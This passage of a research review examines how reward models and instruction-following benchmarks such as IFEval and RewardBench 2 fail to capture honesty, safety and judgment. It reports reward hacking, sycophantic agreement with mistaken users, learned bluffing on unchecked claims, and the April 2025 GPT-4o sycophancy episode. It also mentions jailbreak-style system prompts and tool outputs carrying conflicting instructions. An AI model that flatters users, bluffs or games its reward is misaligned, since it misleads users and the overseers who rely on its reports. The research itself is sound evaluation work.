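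They measure the spread by reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's mean score for that prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are answers, and $r$ is the reward score. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. This bound applies to improvement in both true quality and the reward score.

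Suppose a policy writes three kinds of tiramisu recipe equally often, and two reward models score them on the same scale:

| Recipe | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and clear (best) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Complete but muddled | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Missing the mascarpone (worst) | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Reward variance** | 0.00007 | 0.107 |

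Model A is perfectly accurate, but its variance is 1,600 times smaller than Model B's. With everything else in the formula equal, its minimum training time is about 12 times as long, since the cube root of 1,600 is about 12. Training with Model B quickly gets the policy to include the mascarpone, but with enough training the policy will also learn to write muddled recipes. Model A is clearly better for best-of-N sampling, because it always picks the best recipe available, and it doesn't matter how far that recipe's score is above the others.

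Reward variance also depends on the policy. Model A might give another policy's recipes clearly different scores if that policy made larger mistakes. Razin and colleagues therefore conclude that no benchmark can find the best reward model for every policy by measuring accuracy alone. Low variance could help explain the lineage effect, but so could errors that a reward model makes only on an unfamiliar policy's answers, and the PPO results do not separate these two explanations.

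The proofs simplify real training by assuming exact calculations instead of samples. The result comparing accurate and inaccurate reward models also assumes that the probability of each possible answer can be adjusted separately. Experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters nevertheless supported the theory. In some of them, training a policy with a higher-variance reward model worked better than training it with the true reward.

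Precise IF has the same limit, since it records which answer scores highest but not by how much.

### Newer attempts to predict training results

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not found a benchmark that reliably predicts training results. *R-Align* compares two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that have similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and PPE's human preferences. Each was used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, which the paper treats as reward hacking.

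*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can suit individual users, compares its ranking of reward models with their rankings when used for best-of-N sampling and PPO. The rank correlations are weak, at 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, though two other personalized benchmarks do worse, with values between 0.03 and 0.14. All of these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of six reward models, so the comparison probably covers very few models. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the benchmark scores above 0.9, but the other two still score about 0.7 despite having almost no rank correlation.

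A reward model's effects can also differ by subject. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, replacing a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one improved the policy's accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition by about 3%, while programming results changed by less than 1%. A single downstream test would have missed this difference.

### Two readings of the low correlation

IFEval's low correlations may mean that it is a poor summary of general quality. The votes suggest this, and so does the Skywork-trained policy in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, which did best on both chat tests despite its lower strict IFEval score. Someone choosing a reward model for a general chat assistant by its IFEval result could easily choose the wrong one.

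The other interpretation is that IFEval measures something the other tests miss. If it correlated perfectly with mathematics and chat results, there would be no reason to run it. Malik and colleagues lean towards this view and describe IFEval and PopQA as less inherently related to other skills. A skill can also be important even if it correlates weakly with votes. GPQA's correlation was as low as IFEval's, but people with science questions still need correct answers.

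A low correlation alone can't show which interpretation is right, because a test full of random errors would also correlate weakly with everything. Random error probably explains little of the IFEval result in the voting experiment, because the accuracies' margins of error would shrink a true correlation by about a fifth at most. Testing whether the score predicts constraint following on new prompts would provide better evidence.

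Wen and colleagues ran such a test with 300 new instructions from an online chat service. A language model wrote eight answers to each instruction, and human annotators marked which constraints each answer met. Fifteen scorers, mostly language models acting as judges, then picked the best answer to each instruction, and the researchers calculated the share of constraints those answers met.

Without a checklist, scorers' results on Precise IF had a correlation of 0.84 with the quality of their picks, calculated from the published results. The correlation was 0.95 for IF-RewardBench, the group's own benchmark. The instructions went beyond constraints that a program can check, so skill with checkable constraints seems to carry over to other kinds.

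The two interpretations are therefore compatible. The score is informative about constraint following but much less so about overall quality, which is a reason to report it separately instead of averaging it with other tests.

The evidence is weaker for conventional reward models, because they made up only three of the fifteen scorers. On Precise IF, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored more than twice as high as the small judge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But on the new instructions, the answers Skywork picked met 81.7% of the constraints, compared with 81.5% for Qwen's picks.

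## Honesty and harm avoidance, which the checker cannot see

IFEval's verifier takes only the constraint and the text of the answer as input. It has no source of facts and no information about who might act on the answer, so its result can't depend on whether the answer is true or could hurt someone.

### False answers and justified refusals

The only constraint in the ice-rink prompt from Zhou and colleagues is that the answer contain fewer than 487 words. The table shows how the verifier would treat the sample answer and three invented alternatives.

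| Answer | Verifier |
|---|---|
| John Gamgee, London, 1876 (the sample answer) | Pass |
| John Gamgee, London, 1976 (false date) | Pass |
| "I don't know who built it." | Pass |
| An accurate 600-word history of the rink | Fail |

The honest "I don't know" passes only because the constraint sets a maximum length. If the user had asked for at least 400 words, that answer would fail, and 400 words of invented history would pass.

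The verifier can also score refusals wrongly. One prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark treats a refusal as the right answer because such a device can cause infections and scarring. If the prompt also asked for exactly four bullet points, a building guide with four bullet points would pass the verifier, and "I can't help with that." would fail.

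That refusal would fail 18 of IFEval's 25 constraint types, including those that require a title, a postscript, JSON or a particular closing phrase. It would pass the ban on commas and, normally, the ban on listed words. The other five types limit the number of words or sentences, or how often a keyword, a letter or a fully capitalized word appears. The refusal would usually pass a maximum and fail a minimum. If a policy refused in four bullet points, it would get credit only for the bullet points.

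The test therefore gives sensible results only when its prompts are harmless. IFEval's prompts for limericks and résumés are generally harmless, so its score contains almost no information about how a policy handles a dangerous request.

### Factuality and safety in RewardBench 2

This gap would matter little if reward models that favour compliant answers also favoured true and safe ones. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues scored the same reward models on Precise IF, Factuality and Safety, so these qualities can be compared. In all three subsets, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer out of four.

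Each of the 475 Factuality items has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. In an item about cricket, one of the wrong answers invents a scoring bonus for hitting sixes. Nine language models wrote the answers and were sometimes told to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed.

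Those labels are only as reliable as the two models' shared knowledge, and the filter probably removed many of the hardest cases. More than half of the items use planted errors, which reward models detected more easily than natural ones. The subset also doesn't test whether a reward model rewards an honest admission of ignorance.

Each of the 450 Safety items has one answer that at least partly declines the request and three that comply. The prompts come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. GPT-4o graded the answers with a separate rubric for each category, and the researchers checked every item by hand. They left out categories where people disagree about the right behaviour, such as subjective questions.

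A reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect Safety score, even if it also preferred refusing harmless requests. Most recent models declined the Safety requests, so the researchers got many of the compliant answers from weak models, from one with deliberately little safety training, or by using system prompts that override a model's safeguards. A reward model could reject some of those answers for being badly written, which may also raise its score.

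Even with these limits, the subsets show that the three qualities can vary independently. The researchers trained reward models on the Tülu preference data (270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o) and on the Skywork data (80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets). The table gives the scores with Tülu data, then with Skywork data.

| Reward model built on | Precise IF | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
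| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 35.6 → 37.5 | 74.3 → 62.9 | 81.1 → 88.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 33.1 → 39.4 | 72.6 → 63.2 | 81.3 → 90.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B RL | 35.0 → 38.8 | 72.4 → 60.2 | 81.8 → 89.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 31.9 → 31.9 | 69.1 → 60.6 | 78.4 → 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.0 → 38.1 | 75.4 → 62.5 | 86.7 → 92.0 |

In the first row, switching to Skywork data gained three Precise IF items out of 160, lost 54 Factuality items out of 475 and gained 31 Safety items out of 450. Precise IF rose in three of the five rows, fell in one and stayed the same in one. Factuality fell and safety rose in all five, so no single score could have tracked both.

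Each score comes from the best of several training runs, so the models may differ in settings such as the learning rate as well as in their data. The factuality drop may also be partly an artefact. GPT-4o judged Tülu's preference data and helped label the Factuality subset, so reward models trained on its judgments may have an advantage there.

Comparisons between leading scorers show the same separation:

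| Scorer | Precise IF | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9 | 74.1 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 41.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9 | 81.3 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 57.5 | 67.4 | 90.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 |

The first three models tie on Precise IF, but their scores differ by up to 8.6 points on Factuality and 8.0 on Safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 20 points higher than QRM-Gemma on Precise IF but lower on Factuality and Safety. The Safety scores of commercial judges may be slightly inaccurate because their providers' content filters may have blocked some prompts.

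Across the 21 scorers in the benchmark's main results, Precise IF has a correlation of 0.20 with Factuality and −0.19 with Safety, calculated from the published scores. With so few scorers, both correlations are consistent with no relationship. These scorers are also the 21 with the best averages. A scorer that is weak on one subset has to be strong on others to be included, so trade-offs look more common than they are. The qualities don't have to conflict, since Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads on Precise IF and is at or near the top on both other subsets.

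### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A reward model can recognize a correct answer and still score it lower once the user has suggested a wrong one. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or to agree with them when they are wrong. Sharma and others (2023) linked it to preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) summarizes their finding that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

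In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer reward models have the same problem. They took multiple-choice questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and kept only those on which the reward model scored the right answer highest. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt and scored the options again. A reward model should always ignore a wrong suggestion, but the five they tested sided with the user in 24% to 63% of such cases.

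Three of the five also appear in RewardBench 2's main results, so their scores can be compared. The last two rows come from the same researchers' tests of hedging and stated confidence.

| | Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise IF | 66.3% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Factuality | 84.6% | 79.9% | 74.3% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 94.0% | 89.6% |
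| Sides with a user's wrong answer | 30.8% | 23.7% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | 27.1 points | 23.1 points | 22.6 points |
| Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The best model on Precise IF is also the best on Factuality and Safety, but it favors responses that agree with mistaken users more often than the second model does, and it penalizes hedging the most. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that a model can score well on all three subsets and still be considerably sycophantic.

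A reward model may learn to favour agreement because agreement often goes with correctness in its training data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tested this by adding sycophantic answers to question-answering data in varying proportions. When agreement stopped predicting the better answer, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47%, slightly worse than chance. Because the data was constructed for the test, the result shows that reward models can learn this shortcut, but not how often they do.

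Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when a policy is optimized against such a reward. Suppose the policy initially agrees with a user's mistake with probability $p$, every agreeing answer has reward $a$, and every correcting answer has reward $c$. After ideal training, the probability of agreement is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta a}}{p\,e^{\beta a} + (1-p)\,e^{\beta c}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of optimization, which is higher when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is weaker.

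Suppose a user wrongly believes that traditional tiramisu contains cream cheese, and the policy agrees 30% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward one point higher for agreeing, training raises that rate to 54%. If the reward is instead one point higher for correcting the user, the rate falls to 14%. A policy that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time rises to 2.7% under the reward for agreeing, because there is little sycophancy to amplify. If the user also asked for no commas and every answer complied, the verifier's score would be 100% in all of these cases.

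In practice, rewards vary within each group of answers. The general result compares the average of $e^{\beta r}$ in the two groups, where $r$ is an answer's reward. Under strong optimization, a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can therefore increase sycophancy.

To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N increased, best-of-N sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest.

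The reward models preferred correction on most questions, so optimizing against them often helps. The endorsing answers were also written on request, and the mistakes a policy makes naturally may be less persuasive.

### Where the sycophancy comes from

A sycophantic policy does not necessarily have a sycophantic reward model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models (SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B). It used three benchmarks, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it matches the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

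Most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Tülu's agreement with users' opinions rose the most, from 84.8% to 92.0%, while its rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 50.9% to 45.1%.

This is good evidence that preference training does not cause all sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence about reward models. All three projects trained directly on preference pairs with DPO or a similar method, without a separate reward model scoring new answers. GPT-4o also judged Tülu's pairs, so that comparison does not test human preferences. Shapira and colleagues did compare a policy before and after PPO with a reward model, and found it more sycophantic afterwards.

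OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then had a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Sycophancy rose in five of the six comparisons, although only two rises were larger than 1.5 points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. One training run per model can't show that the verifiable rewards caused these increases, and agreeing with an opinion is not always a fault. But a developer who tracked only the verifiable rewards would have missed the change.

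Replacing human labels with AI labels does not reliably solve the problem either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences from Google's Gemma model, which was guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward increased with sycophancy. Adding a penalty made the trained policies less sensitive to whether the user said they liked or disliked a text, including for a type of text absent from the training data.

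### Penalties for honest uncertainty

Under the definition from Askell and colleagues, an honest assistant is calibrated as well as accurate, so it should express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Fein and colleagues tested this by comparing "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". They argue that a good reward model should rank four kinds of answer in this order:

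1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

Preferring a direct correct answer to a hedged one is reasonable, since needless doubt makes an answer less useful, but the reward models penalized hedging much more than this justifies. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. On mathematics questions, Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

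The preference for direct answers also depended little on whether the reward model could identify the right answer. On questions where Skywork's model failed to do so, it still scored the direct version of the right answer higher than the hedged one in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

In a related test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to an answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a reward model would prefer high confidence on questions where it can identify the right answer and low confidence on the rest. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness was at most 0.35, and close to zero for the oldest model.

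Earlier work found similar biases. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models gave higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence, whether the answer was the chosen or rejected one in its pair. Wording can have a different effect from a stated confidence score. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how language models express uncertainty, previous research found that reward models scored plain statements above both hedged and emphatic ones, and gave hedged statements negative rewards.

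Fein and colleagues largely removed the hedging penalty. They found the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates hedged from direct answers, and subtracted it before the model scored an answer. The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Two versions of a reward model can therefore score honest uncertainty very differently and still get the same benchmark result. The method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users' wrong answers also reduced agreement with their right ones or caused other problems.

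When a checker's result is the training reward, paying for claims it can't confirm can teach a model to bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked small models whether a Python function was correct. Answering "buggy" earned a reward $r$ only if the model supplied an input that made the function fail. Answering "correct" always earned $b$, because the reward did not check that answer. If the model can find a valid input with probability $p$, reporting the bug pays better on average only when

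$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One coding model started with $p = 0.735$. If both answers earned the same reward, the ratio would be 0.735, so calling buggy programs correct would earn more on average. Across several tasks, no run with a starting ratio above 1 ended with the model mostly bluffing, while most runs that started well below 1 did. In one logic task, a simple probe could still read the right answer from the model's internal state after the model had stopped giving it.

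The researchers designed these rewards to favor bluffing. An instruction to avoid commas does not favor it, because true and false answers earn the same reward. A 400-word minimum comes closer to favoring it, because it rewards a long invented answer but not a short admission of ignorance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A GPT-4o update shows how these problems can reach users. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

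The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Earlier that week, in a shorter account titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

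Several kinds of evaluation failed to stop the release:

- *Offline tests* of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good.
- *A/B tests*, in which a small share of users tried the new version, suggested that people liked it.
- *Safety tests* that could block a launch focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users.
- *Expert testers* reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

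OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines already discouraged it. The company gave more weight to the positive numbers than to the testers' doubts, and later called that decision wrong. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

Neither account mentions IFEval or any other test of checkable constraints, so the episode doesn't show that such a test misled anyone. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The episode is better evidence that a broad set of tests can leave gaps. OpenAI's evaluations included the opinions of real users, but the company still missed a serious problem because none of its release tests measured it.

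### Whether other tests fill the gap

Researchers who use IFEval can fairly reply that no single benchmark claims to cover everything. Zhou and colleagues present IFEval as a test of instruction following, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* states that its method does not replace safety alignment. It is reasonable for a benchmark to leave out honesty and harm avoidance as long as other evaluations measure them.

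Researchers who use IFEval or IFBench to evaluate reward models often don't add separate downstream tests of honesty or harm avoidance. Of the fourteen papers from 2025 and 2026 whose downstream tests were compared earlier, seven used IFEval or IFBench. None of those seven listed a benchmark for safety, sycophancy or calibration among its main downstream tests, though some included factual questions, such as PopQA or TriviaQA. The two papers that did test the safety of selected answers or trained policies used neither IFEval nor IFBench. Fourteen papers are a small sample, and some of the seven did test the reward model itself on safety pairs.

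Adding a test for honesty may not be enough if the other tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including IFEval, gave no credit for "I don't know". It argues that a model that admits uncertainty could do well on a dedicated honesty test and still look worse overall. The argument fits IFEval less well than it fits a quiz, because a short admission of ignorance can pass by meeting a word limit, although IFEval never gives credit for the honesty itself.

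The paper proposes changing the main benchmarks instead. A question would state a confidence threshold $t$, and a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering. The rule suits questions with one right answer better than requests for poems or emails.

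Averaging can also hide a loss in a broad benchmark. The main score in RewardBench 2 is the plain average of its six subsets. When Malik and colleagues replaced Tülu data with Skywork data for the reward model built on Tülu 3 8B SFT, that average rose from 63.5 to 66.7. Most of the gain came from Focus, a subset about staying on topic, which rose by 22.4 points. The new reward model got 54 more factuality items wrong, but someone choosing by the average would still have picked it.

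## Ambiguous, conflicting and mistaken instructions

A policy also needs judgment when an instruction has several possible meanings, contradicts another instruction or is based on a mistake. Tests built from checkable instructions contain very few such cases, because researchers remove them before giving the prompts to any model.

### How researchers remove ambiguity

Zhou and colleagues limited IFEval to instructions that a program can check and deleted prompts whose instructions conflicted. These restrictions exclude a request to "generate detailed reasoning processes but do not overexplain", one of their examples of an unclear standard.

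Malik and colleagues made similar choices for RewardBench 2. In Precise IF, they dropped constraints that made no sense for a request, such as a rule about variable names in a question unrelated to code. They also left some categories out of the Safety subset because people disagree about the right behaviour. These include underspecified queries (which lack information the model needs), requests for something the model is unable to produce, and requests that treat the model as a person.

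Removing such cases makes sense because a label is reliable only if different people would assign the same one. People who agree that an answer has 103 words may still disagree about whether the model should have asked a question first. But if every instruction has one meaning and none conflict, a policy that obeys literally and one that obeys sensibly will often give the same answer, and the test then can't distinguish them.

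Even after this cleaning, some instructions remain hard to follow together. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) rules out contradictory pairs and then measures how hard the remaining pairs are to follow together. In prompts with ten instructions, this difficulty correlated with compliance at about −0.37, so harder combinations tended to score lower.

### A word limit with no room for a warning

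In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm pregnant. Write a tiramisu recipe in at most 20 words." The usual recipe contains raw eggs, and 20 words are too few for both the recipe and a warning. The table shows four possible answers and how IFEval would score each.

| Answer | Words | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comply and omit the warning*: "Whisk yolks with sugar, fold in mascarpone and whipped whites, layer with ladyfingers dipped in coffee, chill, dust with cocoa." | 20 | Pass | Pass |
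| *Exceed the limit and say so*: the same recipe, then on a new line "This is over your limit, but raw eggs can carry salmonella. Use pasteurised eggs while pregnant." | 36 | Fail | Pass |
| *Ask*: "May I use more words? Tiramisu usually contains raw eggs, which are risky in pregnancy." | 15 | Pass | Pass |
| *Change the recipe*: "Fold whipped cream into mascarpone and sugar, layer with ladyfingers dipped in coffee, chill, dust with cocoa. No raw eggs." | 20 | Pass | Pass |

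Only the answer with both the usual recipe and the warning fails the strict check. It passes the loose check because that check deletes the last line, which is the warning. The question passes only because it is short, and it would fail if the user had asked for a particular closing phrase instead of a word limit.

The fourth answer is probably the best because it avoids having to choose between the limit and the warning. It gets the same score as the first answer, even though the first could make the user ill.

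If the egg-free version were not an option, the best answer would depend on why the user set the limit. A user writing a recipe card could easily fit another sentence, but a form that cuts off extra text would drop the warning anyway, so asking the user a question would be more useful in that case. The prompt doesn't give the reason, and including it wouldn't change the verifier's score.

Neither existing benchmark could easily test a reward model's preference among these answers. PPE would label the first answer correct and the second incorrect, and so would penalize a reward model that preferred the warning. Precise IF's manual quality check would probably remove the prompt.

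### Questions with no right answer

*Inverse IFEval* restores some of these cases. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) listed habits that models pick up from example answers during training, such as spelling correctly and adding comments to code, then wrote instructions that go against those habits. The benchmark has 1,012 questions in eight types, half in Chinese and half in English. Judge models grade the answers because a simple program could not. Choosing a judge model and prompt for each type raised agreement with human experts from 88% to 98%.

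Question Correction is the type closest to a mistaken instruction. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. A good response points out that none of the options is right. One IFEval constraint requires the model to answer with one of the listed options. If this question included that constraint, any of the four wrong numbers would pass and 1,520 would fail.

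Question Correction was the hardest type for most models, and half of the 22 scored below 30% on the English version. In most of the other types, a model scores well by following an unusual instruction exactly. Deliberately Incorrect Answers, for example, requires the model to get a set number of easy questions wrong.

| Model (English questions) | Question Correction | Deliberately Incorrect Answers | All eight types |
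|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.9% | 32.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 60.0% | 75.3% | 73.7% |
| o3 (high) | 56.7% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 34.8% | 21.9% | 40.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 29.6% | 90.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 5.9% | 58.4% | 54.2% |

Across the 22 models, scores on these two types have a correlation of 0.07, calculated from the published English results. A model that can follow a strange instruction exactly is therefore not much more likely to notice that a question is faulty. The overall score mostly reflects the first skill.

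Written reasoning also affected the two skills differently. Zhang and colleagues report that models did better overall when they reasoned before answering. On Question Correction, however, the Instruct versions of both Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B beat the Thinking versions in both languages. Practice on problems with known answers may teach a model to expect a correct option, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation. Question Correction has only 45 items in each language, so small differences between models mean little.

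Rankings also changed, with Qwen3-235B Instruct coming 5th on IFEval and 15th on *Inverse IFEval*. *Inverse IFEval* doesn't claim that its instructions are useful in practice, and compares them to IQ test puzzles. Expert reviewers removed questions with vague wording or logical contradictions, so the benchmark covers faulty questions and odd instructions but not real ambiguity.

### Instructions that contradict each other

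In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested contradictory instructions directly. They wrote 100 requests, such as an email asking for a product demonstration, and had GPT-4o add constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradicted the existing ones. One prompt asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later asks for at least ten.

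Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They rewrote any debatable conflict. For instance, if the original constraint was 150 to 200 words, "the email must be brief" would not count as a contradiction, because "brief" has no fixed limit. The benchmark has 864 prompts with one conflict each, and others with up to six.

When asked whether a prompt contained a conflict, the better models usually answered correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. But when given only the prompt, the same models often did not mention the conflict. GPT-4o answered directly in 97.5% of cases with one or two conflicts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model on this measure, mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36% and chose a resolution itself in the other 9%.

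Scoring with a verifier would encourage this silence. No email can have exactly five sentences and at least ten, so every response fails at the prompt level. At the instruction level, a five-sentence email meets one of the two length constraints, while a three-sentence message pointing out the contradiction meets neither. That message would probably also omit the required phrases and keywords.

### Instructions from different sources

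Some conflicts between instructions have an agreed answer because one source has priority. A developer's system prompt usually outranks the user's message, and the user's message outranks text the model reads while using a tool, such as a web page.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests both rules. In one set of cases, the system prompt restricts how the model may use a tool, and the user asks for something the restriction forbids. In the other, the user's request is harmless, but the tool's output contains an instruction that conflicts with it. The benchmark varies how strictly the prompt states the priorities, how the user words the request, and how the tool's output presents the conflicting instruction.

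*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the idea to more than a few levels of priority. To create conflicting instructions, it first uses a language model to check whether each constraint has a clear opposite. "Respond in English" does, because another instruction can require French. The benchmark leaves out constraints that are too vague to contradict, so it also begins by removing ambiguity.

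Priority rules make labels reliable again because a known ranking determines which instruction the model should follow. They don't help when both instructions come from the same person, as in *ConInstruct*, or when a single instruction has two meanings.

### Asking a clarifying question

Su and Cardie tested ambiguous questions in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026). They drew 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that earlier researchers had sorted by whether they have more than one reasonable answer. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses starred in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

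The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when told to answer the same questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, in up to about 5% of responses to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer.

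The gap may be smaller than measured. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgments reflect a tendency to say "ambiguous" rather than an ability to recognize ambiguity. An answer that named all three actresses would presumably count as a direct answer, although it handles the ambiguity well. The ten models are also fairly old by late 2026 standards.

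Su and Cardie suggest, without testing it, that training is responsible because annotators reward responses that seem helpful. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalize hedged answers. Reward models may also penalize clarifying questions, since these postpone the answer altogether, but that is a guess.

Telling a model to ask questions doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method therefore has one reward for asking at the right time and another for asking a good question. The second compares how likely a fixed reference model finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

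$$\text{gain} = \log p(a^* \mid x, u) - \log p(a^* \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation without the user's reply, $u$ is the reply and $a^*$ is the correct answer. Suppose the user means the 1999 film, and the reference model gives the right actress a probability of 0.3 without the reply. If the policy asks "Which film?" and the reply raises the probability to 0.9, the gain is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If it asks "Can you tell me more?" and the reply leaves the probability at 0.3, the gain is 0.

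Outcomes can also show whether a question was worth asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used 700 underspecified software tasks to measure which kinds of missing information most affected whether an agent completed the task. It then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to ask for useful information that a user could realistically supply. With answers from a simulated user, the model reached 88% of the performance possible with complete instructions, matching GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

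Both projects get reliable scores from ambiguous requests because the researchers already have the missing information and hide it from the model. This works for factual questions and for code that has to pass tests. It is harder for a poem or an email, where even the user may not know in advance which version they would prefer.

### Few of these tests cover reward models

Nearly all of these experiments test policies rather than reward models. The exception is IF-RewardBench, in which Wen and colleagues included conflicts between system prompts and users. In these conflicts, the best conventional reward model mostly gave higher scores to responses that followed the user.

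| Situation | Tests | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or unusual instruction | *Inverse IFEval* | Policies |
| Contradictory constraints from one user | *ConInstruct* | Policies |
| System prompt against user | *IH-Benchmark* | Policies |
| System prompt against user | IF-RewardBench | Reward models and judges |
| User against tool output | *IH-Benchmark* | Policies |
| Ambiguous question | *Knowing but Not Showing* | Policies |
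| Underspecified software task | *Asking What Matters* | Policies |

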